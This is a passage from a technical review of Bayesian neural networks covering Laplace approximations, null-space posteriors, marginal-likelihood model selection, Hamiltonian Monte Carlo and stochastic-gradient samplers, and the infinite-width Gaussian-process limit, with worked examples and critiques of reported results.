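With one output, this is the epistemic term in MacKay's error bars, so his 1992 formula already linearised the network. In *Improving Predictions of Bayesian Neural Nets via Local Linearization* (2021), Immer, Korzepa and Bauer argued that linearising is necessary for consistency. The GGN is the exact curvature of the linearised model, so building the Gaussian from the GGN already replaces the network with that model, which should then also be used for prediction.

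Roy and colleagues found that linearising raised accuracy on MNIST from 14.6% to 92.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it raised the accuracy of a network with 270,000 weights from 71.7% to 86.3%. Linearising keeps the average output equal to the trained network's output, so it does not reduce accuracy relative to the trained network in regression. It can reduce accuracy in classification, because averaging the softmax over outputs with different variances can change which class has the highest probability.

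Even after linearising, the predicted variance still depends partly on which of several equivalent weight settings training reached. For example, the weights (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) compute the same function. If the squared training inputs sum to 1 and both the noise and the prior have variance 1, the predicted variance at x = 1 is 0.81 for the first setting and 0.67 for the second. If the squared inputs sum to 100, both variances are 0.010. The remaining dependence therefore has the largest effect when data are scarce, which is also when error bars are most important.

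Roy and colleagues propose following the curve instead of the tangent by taking many small random steps, recomputing the GGN after each, and moving only in directions that change the predictions on the training data. Linearised Laplace corresponds to taking a single step. Using the original network for predictions, their method reached 98.7% accuracy on MNIST and 90.5% on CIFAR-10. All the methods used the same prior width, and some of the gap to linearised Laplace may be because that width suited linearised Laplace badly.

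These experiments are weaker evidence about calibration. The paper reports an ECE of 0.137 for the new method on MNIST, with average confidence of 98.8% and accuracy of 98.7%. ECE weighted by group size cannot exceed the sum of the average shortfall from full confidence (1.2%) and the error rate (1.3%), which is 0.025. The published ECE column must therefore measure something else or contain a mistake.

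### The null-space posterior

The weight directions that the data leave undetermined complicate sampling, but a network can also be wrong in these directions without the training data revealing it. *Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) builds a posterior from these directions alone. It is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with the prior's variance in every direction where the GGN is zero and no variance in the others.

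If a quadratic passes through two training points, at x = 0 and x = 1, it still does after any multiple of x(x − 1) is added. With a prior variance of 1 on each of the three coefficients, the null-space posterior gives the prediction a standard deviation of 0 at the two points, 0.18 halfway between them and 1.41 at x = 2. For a neural network, samples from the null-space posterior likewise leave the linearised outputs unchanged at the training points but can change them elsewhere.

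To draw a sample, the method starts with a random vector and removes everything that would change a training prediction. It does this one batch at a time, because handling the whole data set at once would mean inverting a matrix with a row for every output of every example. Processing one batch slightly undoes the work on the others, so the method repeats the cycle until the vector settles. With batches of 32 examples and ten outputs per example, the matrices to invert are only 320 by 320, and each full cycle takes about as much computation as one pass of training. This let the group apply the method to image classifiers with 28 million weights without storing a covariance matrix.

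Miani and colleagues' case against linearised Laplace is less convincing. They define underfitting as an average prediction that differs from the trained network's on the training data, but then criticise linearised Laplace for having positive variance there, even though its average output matches the network's exactly. Positive variance at a training point is also correct whenever the labels are noisy. The null-space posterior is what Bayes' rule gives for a linearised network with no noise, so it suits clean image labels better than, say, medical diagnoses on which doctors disagree.

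It also changed very little on ordinary test images. In the group's CIFAR-10 test, the trained network alone and the null-space posterior both had an accuracy of 89.4% and a log-likelihood of −0.422. Last-layer Laplace had the same accuracy and a slightly better log-likelihood, −0.406. A variant for networks with many outputs needs less computation because it preserves each example's loss instead of its outputs. It did much worse, with an accuracy of 85.5% and a log-likelihood of −2.64.

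The null-space variance may be more useful for flagging unfamiliar inputs, though it is not yet dependable. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024) estimated it from a compressed summary of the GGN for an image classifier with 200 million weights, the largest network in this line of work. They held eight classes out of training and measured how often an image from a held-out class received a higher variance than a familiar one, where chance is 0.5. The average over the eight classes was 0.62, against 0.56 for linearised Laplace with the same memory, but the results ranged from 0.37 for odometers to 0.83 for volcanoes and came from a single trained network. On a network with 15,000 weights trained on digits, the method scored 0.26 for pictures of clothing, well below chance, while diagonal Laplace scored 0.94.

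### Setting hyperparameters by the evidence again

The cheap matrices also revived the other half of MacKay's framework. The hard term in his log evidence is log det A. With Kronecker factors, the eigenvalues of a layer's block are all the products aᵢgⱼ of the eigenvalues of the two small matrices, so

$$\log\det A = \sum_{i,j}\log(a_i g_j + \alpha)$$

For the layer with a million weights, two lists of 1,000 eigenvalues are enough. Immer and colleagues used this in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021). Every so often during training, they compute the approximate evidence and adjust the prior widths, one for each layer if desired, by following its gradient. This is MacKay's alternation at a larger scale. For the null-space posterior, the best α even has a closed form, the rank of the GGN divided by ‖ŵ‖². That is MacKay's update with the effective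 number of parameters γ equal to the rank. (Miani and colleagues print the reciprocal, which is the prior variance.)

One worry about the formula is that det A depends on the coordinates we use for the weights. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) argues that the determinant is only one part of an integral, which stays the same if we transform all its parts together.

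Lotfi and colleagues raised a more serious objection in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022). Even when computed exactly, the evidence measures how probable the training data are under the prior. People who choose a network want to know how well it will predict after training, which is a different quantity. The difference is visible if we write the evidence as a product of predictions, each made from the data before it:

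$$\log p(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

The early terms score a model that has seen almost nothing, and they can outweigh the rest.

Suppose 100 measurements have a true mean of 0.25 and noise of standard deviation 1, and their average is also 0.25. Model A fixes the mean at 0. Model B learns it, starting from a Gaussian prior with standard deviation S. With S = 1, the evidence favours B by a factor of 2.2. With S = 1,000, it favours A by a factor of about 440, even though B's posterior barely changes and B still predicts new measurements better.

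As a remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the early terms and scores only the later data given the earlier. If the first ten measurements also average 0.25 and we drop their terms, the log evidence favours B by 1.7 for either value of S. Lotfi and colleagues report that this version follows test performance more closely. But we have to choose how many terms to drop, and the result depends on the order of the data unless we average over several orders. Dropping terms also makes the evidence more like the validation score it was meant to replace.

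The objection is strongest when people compare architectures whose priors nobody chose carefully. Tuning the prior's width within one model is safer. In the example, MacKay's procedure would set S to 0.23, and the evidence would then favour B by a factor of 5.5. However, Lotfi and colleagues show that tuning by the evidence can also overfit or underfit.

### When the Gaussian formula itself is wrong

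Apart from whether the evidence is the right score, the Gaussian can compute it badly. In a regular model, where each function corresponds to one setting of the weights, the curvature grows in proportion to the number of examples N. Each of the k weights then lowers the log evidence by ½ log N, for a total penalty of (k/2) log N. Neural networks are not regular, because whole curves and surfaces of weights give the same function. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers this case, and the leading penalty becomes λ log N, where λ, the learning coefficient, is at most k/2. (It is unrelated to MacKay's curvatures λᵢ.)

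The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of weights whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε approaches zero. Apart from logarithmic factors, this volume is proportional to ε^λ. A regular model with two weights has a bowl-shaped minimum, and the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an ellipse with area proportional to ε, so λ = 1.

The model y = abx plus noise has two weights, a and b. If the true product ab is zero, the loss is proportional to a²b², so it is minimized everywhere on both axes. The region where the loss is within ε of its minimum is a cross-shaped strip around the axes, with an area proportional to √ε times a logarithm. The exponent of ε gives λ = ½, whereas the regular formula, half the number of weights, gives 1.

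With a prior of standard deviation 1 on each weight, and inputs and noise each of variance 1, we can calculate the penalty exactly if we ignore the random noise in the training loss.

| Examples N | Exact penalty | Gaussian at the peak | (k/2) log N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 0 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1 | 0 | 13.8 |

The exact penalty rises by 1.9 when the data grow a hundredfold. This is slightly less than ½ log 100 = 2.3 because the logarithm in the area contributes a correction of −log log N. The regular formula overestimates the rise, giving 4.6. The Laplace approximation underestimates it because the prior puts the posterior's peak at a = b = 0, where the second derivatives of the loss are all zero. The Gaussian is therefore as wide as the prior, and the penalty is zero for any amount of data.

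Adding α to the GGN stops flat directions from making the determinant zero, but it does not solve the problem, because the Gaussian still uses the curvature at one point, while the evidence depends on the volume of the whole region of weights that fit the data well. Nobody can calculate λ exactly for realistic deep networks, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights around a trained solution.

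## Sampling the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian around one solution. Sampling does not assume a shape for the posterior, and the average prediction over the samples approaches the exact Bayesian model average as the number of samples grows. Drawing weights from the prior and keeping those that fit the data is infeasible for a real network, so samplers use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC starts from one setting of the weights and repeatedly moves to another, following rules that make the chain spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

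### Why a random walk is too slow

The oldest such rule is the Metropolis algorithm of 1953. Let

$$U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$$

which is the training loss with weight decay, up to a constant. Add a small random number to every weight. If this lowers U, move to the new weights. If it raises U by Δ, move with probability exp(−Δ), and otherwise stay put and count the current weights again. The evidence cancels out of the difference in U, so nobody has to compute it.

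Random-walk sampling works, but it explores the posterior slowly. In *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, Neal (2011) gives the example of two strongly correlated weights, whose posterior is a ridge with standard deviation 0.14 across and 1.41 along. Steps much longer than 0.14 usually land off the ridge, and the chain rejects them. Shorter steps have no consistent direction, so n of them cover a distance proportional to √n. Moving ten ridge-widths therefore takes around 100 accepted steps, when ten steps in the same direction would be enough. If only one direction is narrow, an occasional long jump can make up for this slow exploration, but a network's posterior has many narrow directions.

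A large number of weights slows the walk even if no direction is narrow. Suppose the posterior is a standard Gaussian in each of a million weights. Changing every weight by a random amount with standard deviation s raises U by 500,000s² on average, so s has to be about 0.0024 for the chain to accept a reasonable share of its proposals. With steps that small, the chain needs several hundred thousand proposals to move each weight by one standard deviation.

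### Adding momentum

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) replaces the random steps with the motion of a particle. Duane, Kennedy, Pendleton and Roweth invented it in 1987 for simulations in particle physics, under the name hybrid Monte Carlo. Neal compares the particle to a frictionless puck sliding over a surface whose height is U. The puck's position is w, and we give it a momentum p with one component per weight. The total energy is

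$$H(w,p) = U(w) + \tfrac12\, p\cdot p$$

A puck's momentum carries it up a slope until it slows and slides back. On a ridge-shaped posterior, the puck bounces from side to side across the narrow direction while travelling steadily along the wide one, so the distance it covers in n steps grows in proportion to n, rather than √n as in a random walk.

One iteration of HMC has three steps:

1. Draw a new momentum p from a standard Gaussian.
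2. Simulate the motion for L small steps of size ε, which gives a proposal (w′, p′).
3. Accept w′ with probability min(1, exp(H(w,p) − H(w′,p′))), and otherwise keep w.

The simulation uses the leapfrog scheme, which updates the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step, and the momentum by another half step:

$$p \leftarrow p - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \varepsilon p, \qquad p \leftarrow p - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w)$$

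Ordinary training computes the same gradient ∇U. Each leapfrog step can reuse the gradient from the end of the previous step, so it requires computing about one new gradient over the whole training set.

A single weight with U = w²/2 has a standard Gaussian posterior, and the gradient of U is w. Suppose the weight starts at w = 1 with p = 0 and ε = 0.1. The first half step gives p = −0.05, the full step gives w = 1 − 0.005 = 0.995, and the last half step gives p = −0.05 − 0.05 × 0.995 = −0.09975. The exact motion would have reached w = 0.99500 and p = −0.09983. H has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4999875, so the algorithm would certainly accept the move.

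The energy error also stays small over a long trajectory. In this example, leapfrog steps keep p²/2 + (1 − ε²/4)w²/2 exactly constant, so H stays within 0.00125 of its starting value however many steps we take. The more obvious scheme, which updates both variables from their old values, multiplies H by 1.01 at every step, so H nearly triples after 100 steps.

If the simulation were exact, H would not change and every proposal would be accepted. The acceptance test corrects for the error introduced by finite steps. This correction is valid because leapfrog is reversible (negating the momentum and running it again leads back to the start) and preserves volume, so the test needs only the values of H at the start and end. If the momentum were not redrawn, H would stay nearly constant, and the particle could never reach weights where U exceeds the total energy it started with.

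### Steps, dimensions and tuning

For the million-weight Gaussian, leapfrog steps of about 0.06 are small enough for a good acceptance rate. Twenty-six of these steps take every weight through a quarter of its oscillation, which makes its new value independent of the old one. The random walk needed several hundred thousand proposals to do the same.

HMC's advantage over a random walk grows with dimension. For a posterior made of d independent parts, Neal shows that the average energy error of a trajectory is proportional to dε⁴. The step size ε therefore has to shrink as d^(−1/4), and the number of steps needed for a fresh sample grows as d^(1/4). For a random walk, it grows as d. Going from 100 weights to a million thus multiplies the number of steps by 10 for HMC and by 10,000 for a random walk. In *Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm*, Beskos, Pillai and colleagues (2010)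 proved the HMC result for independent, identically distributed components. They also found that HMC is most efficient when it accepts 65.1% of its proposals, compared with about 23% for a random walk.

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) lies between the two and is equivalent to HMC with a single leapfrog step. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) gives its step size as proportional to d^(−1/6), compared with d^(−1/2) for the random walk. In *Optimal scaling of MCMC algorithms*, Dobson, Sanz-Serna and Zygalakis (2026) improve on this scaling with gradient-based proposals whose size hardly has to shrink as the dimension grows.

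Real posteriors are harder to sample than these models, mainly because the narrowest direction limits the step size ε. For a Gaussian, leapfrog becomes unstable once ε exceeds twice the smallest standard deviation. Neal compared HMC with random-walk Metropolis on 100 variables with standard deviations from 0.01 to 1.00. Each HMC trajectory used 150 leapfrog steps of about 0.013, and HMC rejected 13% of its proposals. To equalise computing time, he gave the random walk 150 proposals for each HMC trajectory, and it rejected 75% of them. For most of the variables, HMC's estimates of the means had errors about a tenth as large as the random walk's.

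HMC is also more sensitive to bad tuning. If the step size ε is stable in one part of the posterior and unstable in another, a chain that starts in the first part may never enter the second, and its output will look normal but be drastically wrong. Varying ε at random between trajectories reduces this risk. Momentum does not carry the chain between modes separated by regions of very low probability. Neal considers HMC neither better nor worse at this than other samplers that move locally.

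### Neal's networks

In *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method*, Neal (1992) applied HMC to a neural network within months of MacKay's papers. He combined it with simulated annealing, which starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it, so that the chain reached a good region sooner. On a test problem, the method gave good predictions with an indication of their uncertainty. Unlike MacKay's Gaussian approximation, it could bring the predictions arbitrarily close to the exact ones if run for longer. In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, Neal (1992) added comparisons with ordinary training and argued that averaging over sampled networks avoids overfitting without a validation set.

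The largest set of experiments is in Neal's 1994 thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, which he revised as a book with the same title (1996). He found that HMC worked better than simple random walks and that automatic relevance determination also worked under sampling. Large networks gave good results on small data sets when their priors behaved sensibly as the network grew, and he concluded that scarce data do not require a Bayesian to choose a smaller network. Conventional advice was to limit the number of weights, since a point estimate from a large network can overfit. Averaging predictions over the posterior sample makes overfitting less likely, because weights that the data leave undetermined vary across the sample and their effects partly cancel.

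Neal sampled the prior widths, which MacKay had fixed at their best values. He alternated HMC updates of the weights with Gibbs sampling, which draws each α from its distribution given the current weights. With a vague prior on α, these draws centre on roughly k/Σw². The same rule shrank MacKay's widgets, but it is correct here because undetermined weights in a posterior sample take values as large as the prior allows, whereas at the peak they sit near zero. Under a Gaussian posterior with peak ŵ, the expected sum of squares is Σŵ² + (k − γ)/α. Setting this equal to k/α gives α = γ/Σŵ², which is MacKay's update.

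With Gibbs sampling, the prior widths can change slowly. In Neal's example, one constant controls 1,000 weights and their plausible variance spans a factor of four. The typical prior density of the weights then varies by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and U by 693. One HMC iteration can change U by only about 11, so even if HMC updated the constant together with the weights, the chain would need around 320 iterations to produce an independent value. Gibbs sampling is no faster in this case, but it is simpler, and it allows the leapfrog step sizes to be based on the current constants.

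The best-known competitive success of these methods came in 2003, when Neal and Jianguo Zhang won the feature-selection challenge at the NIPS machine-learning conference. Entrants had to classify examples in five data sets with between 500 and 100,000 input variables, many of them useless. Neal and Zhang first cut the inputs to a few hundred at most, using simple significance tests or principal components. They then applied Bayesian models with automatic relevance determination, including neural networks sampled by MCMC and Dirichlet diffusion trees, a Bayesian method that arranges examples in a tree. The win showed that Bayesian averaging could compete with the best methods of the time on data sets with few examples and many inputs. The networks' share of the credit is unclear, because the entry also used diffusion trees and relied on screening the inputs first.

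### Gradients from small batches

HMC needs the gradient over the whole training set at every leapfrog step. Ordinary training uses a minibatch, a small random subset of n examples out of N, and makes hundreds of updates in the time of one full gradient. MCMC became feasible for networks on large data sets, according to *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification* (2024), when Welling and Teh introduced stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) in 2011. Its update is

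$$w \leftarrow w - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\hat g(w) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi$$

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise and ĝ estimates ∇U from a minibatch, multiplying the batch's share of the gradient by N/n. This is ordinary minibatch training with added noise. It is also a single leapfrog step with a fresh momentum, since such a step moves the weights by −(ε²/2)∇U + εp, and η = ε².

SGLD omits the acceptance test, which would need U on all the data, and so accepts two errors. Finite steps distort the distribution even with exact gradients, and the noise in ĝ adds to the noise that the method injects deliberately. Their size is easy to calculate for a standard Gaussian posterior. If ĝ has variance V, the chain settles at a variance of

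$$\frac{1+\eta V/4}{1-\eta/4}$$

instead of 1. Estimating the mean of 10,000 observations from batches of 100 gives V = 100, in units where the posterior has variance 1. With η = 0.01, the exact gradient would put the variance at 1.0025, but the minibatch gradient puts it at 1.25. Cutting η to 0.001 reduces the excess to 2.5%, and the chain then needs ten times as many steps to cover the same ground. Users of SGLD are choosing between bias and computing time.

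Stochastic-gradient HMC, which Chen, Fox and Guestrin introduced in 2014, keeps the momentum from one step to the next. Noisy gradients would keep adding energy to the particle, so the method adds friction to remove it and injects noise to balance the friction. A later variant raises and lowers the step size in cycles. Large steps move the chain to new regions, which small steps then sample with less bias. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) credits Zhang and colleagues with applying such methods to ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, in 2020.

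For decades, nobody could test whether the bias matters in a deep network, because there were no accurate samples for comparison.

### Sixty million epochs

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) set out to produce those samples however much computation it took. Their main network was ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, which they trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. They ran full-batch HMC on 512 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and divided the images evenly among them.

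They changed the usual setup so that the posterior would be well defined. They replaced batch normalisation because it makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch. They left out data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images, because it makes the likelihood random. They also swapped the ReLU for a smooth function, which raised acceptance rates.

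The amount of computation depends on the choice of trajectory length and step size. The prior had variance 1/5 (standard deviation 0.447), and the group reasoned that in a large network the prior largely sets the scale of the posterior. A quarter turn in a Gaussian of that width has length π × 0.447/2 = 0.702. With a step size of 10⁻⁵, each sample takes 70,248 leapfrog steps, and each step requires a pass through all the training data. The idealised Gaussian with a million weights needed only 26 steps. The group could not use larger steps because the acceptance rate fell from 72% at 10⁻⁵ to 46% at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 22% at 10⁻⁴.

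Izmailov and colleagues ran three HMC chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. Each of the 870 samples took roughly an hour and 70,248 passes through the training data (epochs), for a total of about 61 million epochs. Ordinary training took 500 epochs, so one HMC sample took as many epochs as training about 140 networks, and the whole run took as many as training about 122,000. They present HMC as a tool for measurement and say it is impractical for most uses.

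### Whether the chains mixed

No test can prove that an MCMC chain has explored the whole posterior, since there may always be a region it has never visited. One can check whether chains started from different points give the same answers. The usual statistic, R̂, compares the variance of the pooled samples from all chains with the average variance within a chain. It is near 1 if the chains sample the same regions and larger if each chain stays in its own region.

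Izmailov and colleagues computed R̂ for the weights and for the predicted probabilities on test data. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the probabilities on CIFAR-10, and for 98% on IMDB, a set of film reviews that a second network classified as positive or negative. Most values for the weights were small, but some were very large, so the chains were sampling different parts of weight space. For a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one.

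Poor mixing in weight space does not necessarily harm predictions, because two chains can settle among different but equivalent copies of a solution, where the weights differ greatly but represent the same functions. The group concludes that a single chain moves through connected regions containing many different functions. On some test images, the probability that one chain gave to the correct class alternated between near 1 and near 0. On a plane through three samples from the same chain, the posterior density appeared to have three separate peaks, which one Gaussian could not cover.

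Agreement between chains is a more direct check on the reference, and it is good. One chain's predictions picked the same class as the other two combined on 94.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The disagreement on the other 6% reflects both incomplete mixing and the limited number of samples. Even with this much computation, the true Bayesian prediction is uncertain enough that small differences between methods mean little.

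### Accuracy and calibration

On CIFAR-10, one HMC chain had an accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 83.4% for a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and 88.5% for a deep ensemble of 50 networks. HMC also had the highest accuracy and log-likelihood of all the methods on CIFAR-100 and IMDB. On five small regression problems, using networks with a single hidden layer of 50 units, it usually beat the alternatives. On the Boston housing data, two other methods had slightly lower squared error, but HMC had a much better log-likelihood.

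These results show that the exact posterior of a deep network need not predict badly, at least on data like the training data. They are weaker evidence that practitioners should aim for it. SGD does worse without the data augmentation it normally uses, so the gap of six percentage points overstates what averaging adds to a well-trained network. The deep ensemble closed most of that gap with 1/2,400 of the computation HMC needed. The group also used HMC to test different temperatures and priors, and tested it on corrupted images, where it did surprisingly badly.

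The exact posterior, as approximated by HMC, did less well on calibration. HMC was underconfident on CIFAR-10, meaning that its predictions were right more often than their probabilities implied. A single SGD network was very overconfident and had the worst ECE, while the other methods had similar ECEs. Deep ensembles and mean-field variational inference, which fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, were the best calibrated. SGLD came closer than either to HMC's calibration curve, but it was also underconfident, so its probabilities were less accurate than theirs.

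This is consistent with Bayes' rule. Exact Bayesian predictions are calibrated on average over problems drawn from the prior, but CIFAR-10's labels did not come from a network with random Gaussian weights, so the guarantee does not apply to them. Accurate sampling removes approximation error but does not correct any error in the model.

### How close the cheap methods come

Izmailov and colleagues used HMC as a reference to measure how far other methods were from the Bayesian model average, using agreement and total variation. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method picks the same class as HMC. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two methods' class probabilities, averaged over images. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for completely incompatible ones.

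| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Cyclical steps with preconditioning | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
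| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

Preconditioning gives each weight its own step size. The first row shows the best score one could reasonably expect. Stochastic-gradient HMC with cyclical steps closes most of the gap between a single network's score and that one, so minibatch sampling, though biased, did not ruin its predictions here.

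Deep ensembles matched SGLD in agreement with HMC, although they were not designed to sample from the posterior. They also came much closer to HMC than mean-field variational inference did. Izmailov and colleagues write that ensembles beat SGLD on total variation for CIFAR-10 too, but their table shows ensembles behind by a margin too small to matter.

Part of the ranking reflects accuracy, since a classifier that is right on 83.4% of images must disagree on at least 6.2% of the images with one that is right on 89.6%. Accuracy does not explain the whole ranking, because the preconditioned sampler was less accurate than the deep ensemble but still had slightly lower total variation.

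The conference NeurIPS (2021) turned this comparison into a competition. Entrants had to use a prescribed network to match HMC's predictions on CIFAR-10. An extended track added medical images and regression problems with gaps in the training data. Team ApproxBayes (2021), based at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, won both tracks. RIKEN-AIP (2021) traces the winning method to Khan and Rue's "Bayesian learning rule", which derives training algorithms from updates to a distribution over the weights.

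According to the organisers' report, *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), the competition drew hundreds of submissions, and every winning entry used an approximation with several modes. This supports the view that covering several solutions matters more than describing one precisely. But entries were judged by how closely their predictions matched HMC's, and the closest predictions are not necessarily the best calibrated, as the CIFAR-10 results had shown.

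### Faster samplers

More recent work tries to make sampling practical for networks of modest size. A popular baseline is the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a version of HMC that chooses the trajectory length automatically by stopping when the particle starts to turn back. With default settings, NUTS can use up to 1,024 gradient evaluations per sample, and the number varies unpredictably between chains.

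In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) sample the posterior by simulating a particle that moves at constant speed. The gradient of the log posterior changes only its direction, and small random kicks to that direction keep the particle from retracing its path. Each step requires two gradient evaluations. The method omits the acceptance test because energy errors accumulate over all the weights, so keeping acceptance high in a large network would require shorter steps, as it does in HMC. Without the test, the step size must still be small enough to keep the bias below the other errors, and the method sets it by monitoring energy fluctuations.

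The chains start from the members of a deep ensemble, because a random start can leave a sampler stuck in a region of low probability. Each chain runs for 50,000 steps of warm-up and tuning, then 10,000 sampling steps, of which the method keeps 100 or 1,000. This takes 120,000 gradient evaluations per chain, compared with about 1.1 million for NUTS. On a protein regression problem, using networks with two hidden layers of 16 units, training the ensemble took 12 minutes. Sampling took another 20 minutes with the new method and 153 with NUTS. The log-likelihood was −1.02 for the ensemble, −0.75 for the new method and −0.76 for NUTS. NUTS was marginally faster on the smallest data set, which concerned yachts.

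The group then moved to classifiers on which NUTS would have taken weeks, and compared the new method with the ensemble it had started from.

| Data | Weights | Accuracy, ensemble | Accuracy, sampler | Log-likelihood, ensemble | Log-likelihood, sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 7,452 | 95.6% | 97.0% | −0.179 | −0.129 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 61,706 | 91.8% | 92.5% | −0.227 | −0.216 |
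| Film reviews | 68,448 | 71.8% | 71.7% | −0.544 | −0.544 |
| Film reviews, pretrained word vectors | 55,778 | 78.1% | 78.2% | −0.562 | −0.481 |
| Film reviews, pretrained word vectors | 106,190 | 78.6% | 78.8% | −0.507 | −0.491 |

Sampling around each solution usually improved the predicted probabilities, sometimes a lot, but changed the accuracy little except on the digits. The comparison favours the sampler, which used far more computation and averaged at least 100 networks for every ensemble member. A larger ensemble with the same computational budget would have been a fairer comparison. For the larger networks, the results do not establish how close the sampling came to the exact posterior, because there was no reference to check it against.

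Storage also grows. At four bytes per weight, 1,000 samples of the largest network in the table take 425 megabytes per chain, and 100 samples of a network with a billion weights would take 400 gigabytes. Every sampled network also has to run on each new input, unless the user accepts a coarser average over fewer samples.

The size of the data set is a more immediate obstacle. Sommer and colleagues compute every gradient on all the training data and leave minibatch versions to future work. Their running time grew roughly with the square of the number of examples, which they attribute to memory limits in the hardware. *Neural-Inspired Posterior Approximation (NIPA)* (2026) also describes computing the gradients for HMC as infeasible on massive data sets. Minibatches would solve that problem but bring back the gradient noise that biases SGLD.

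## The infinite-width limit and what a prior over weights means

The Laplace approximation and the samplers both start from a prior over the weights, usually an independent Gaussian for each one. But our prior beliefs are usually about the function the network should compute, such as how large its outputs are or how smoothly they vary, rather than about individual weights. In his 1994 thesis, Neal therefore asked which functions a given prior over weights makes probable. We can always draw weights from the prior and plot the resulting function, but in the limit of infinite width we can also answer the question exactly.

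### One hidden layer

Take a network with H hidden units and one output, f(x) = b + Σ vⱼhⱼ(x). Give the weights into every hidden unit the same prior, independently of the other units, and give each output weight vⱼ a mean of zero. The terms vⱼhⱼ(x) are then independent random numbers with the same distribution. If the variance of vⱼ stayed the same as we added units, the variance of the sum would grow in proportion to H, and going from 100 units to 10,000 would make typical outputs ten times larger. Neal prevented this by giving the output weights a standard deviation of ω_v/√H. If the output bias b has variance σ_b², then

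$$\text{Var} f(x) = \sigma_b^2 + H\cdot\frac{\omega_v^2}{H}\,E[h(x)^2] = \sigma_b^2 + \omega_v^2\,E[h(x)^2]$$

which no longer depends on H. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent terms approaches a Gaussian, so f(x) becomes Gaussian as H grows. The same theorem applies jointly to the outputs at several inputs. Their covariance is

$$K(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \omega_v^2\,E[h(x)h(x')]$$

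where the expectation runs over the random weights into a single hidden unit. Products of different units drop out because their output weights are independent with mean zero.

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its covariance function K is also called the kernel. Neal showed that this network's prior over functions converges to a Gaussian process as H goes to infinity.

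The kernel depends on the type of hidden unit and on the prior for the weights into it. Neal showed that the random functions can be smooth or as jagged as Brownian motion. If each hidden unit is a step that jumps from −1 to 1 at a random place, two nearby inputs give different outputs only because of the units that jump between them. The number of those units is proportional to the distance d between the inputs, so the typical difference in output is proportional to √d, as in Brownian motion. With tanh units of moderate slope, every unit changes a little and the difference is proportional to d, which makes the function smooth.

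Neal proved that the limit exists but gave no general formula for the covariance function K. In *Computing with Infinite Networks*, Williams calculated K for sigmoidal and Gaussian hidden units, which made it possible to predict with an infinite network on an ordinary computer.

### Exact predictions

Suppose there are N training examples, with observed outputs t and Gaussian noise of variance σ². Let K be the N × N matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and k* the vector of kernel values between the new input x* and the training inputs. Conditioning one part of a joint Gaussian on another is a standard calculation, and it gives a Gaussian prediction for f(x*) with

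$$\text{mean} = k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} t, \qquad \text{variance} = K(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

For regression with an infinitely wide network, this is the exact Bayesian model average. The evidence is exact too:

$$\log p(t) = -\tfrac12 t^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} t - \tfrac12\log\det(K+\sigma^2 I) - \tfrac N2 \log 2\pi$$

We can therefore tune the noise level and the prior variances as MacKay did, without his Gaussian approximation to the posterior.

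The difficulty is now the number of examples. Storing K for a million examples takes 4 terabytes, as much as MacKay's matrix A for a million weights, and solving the equations takes time proportional to N³. Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle (2022), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks*, put the usual limit for exact inference at a few thousand examples, although one group reached a million in 2019 by spreading the work over several graphics processors. Kernels from deep networks are also slow to evaluate. According to *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023), this rules out recomputing each entry of K whenever the algorithm needs it, a common way to save memory.

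### Deeper networks

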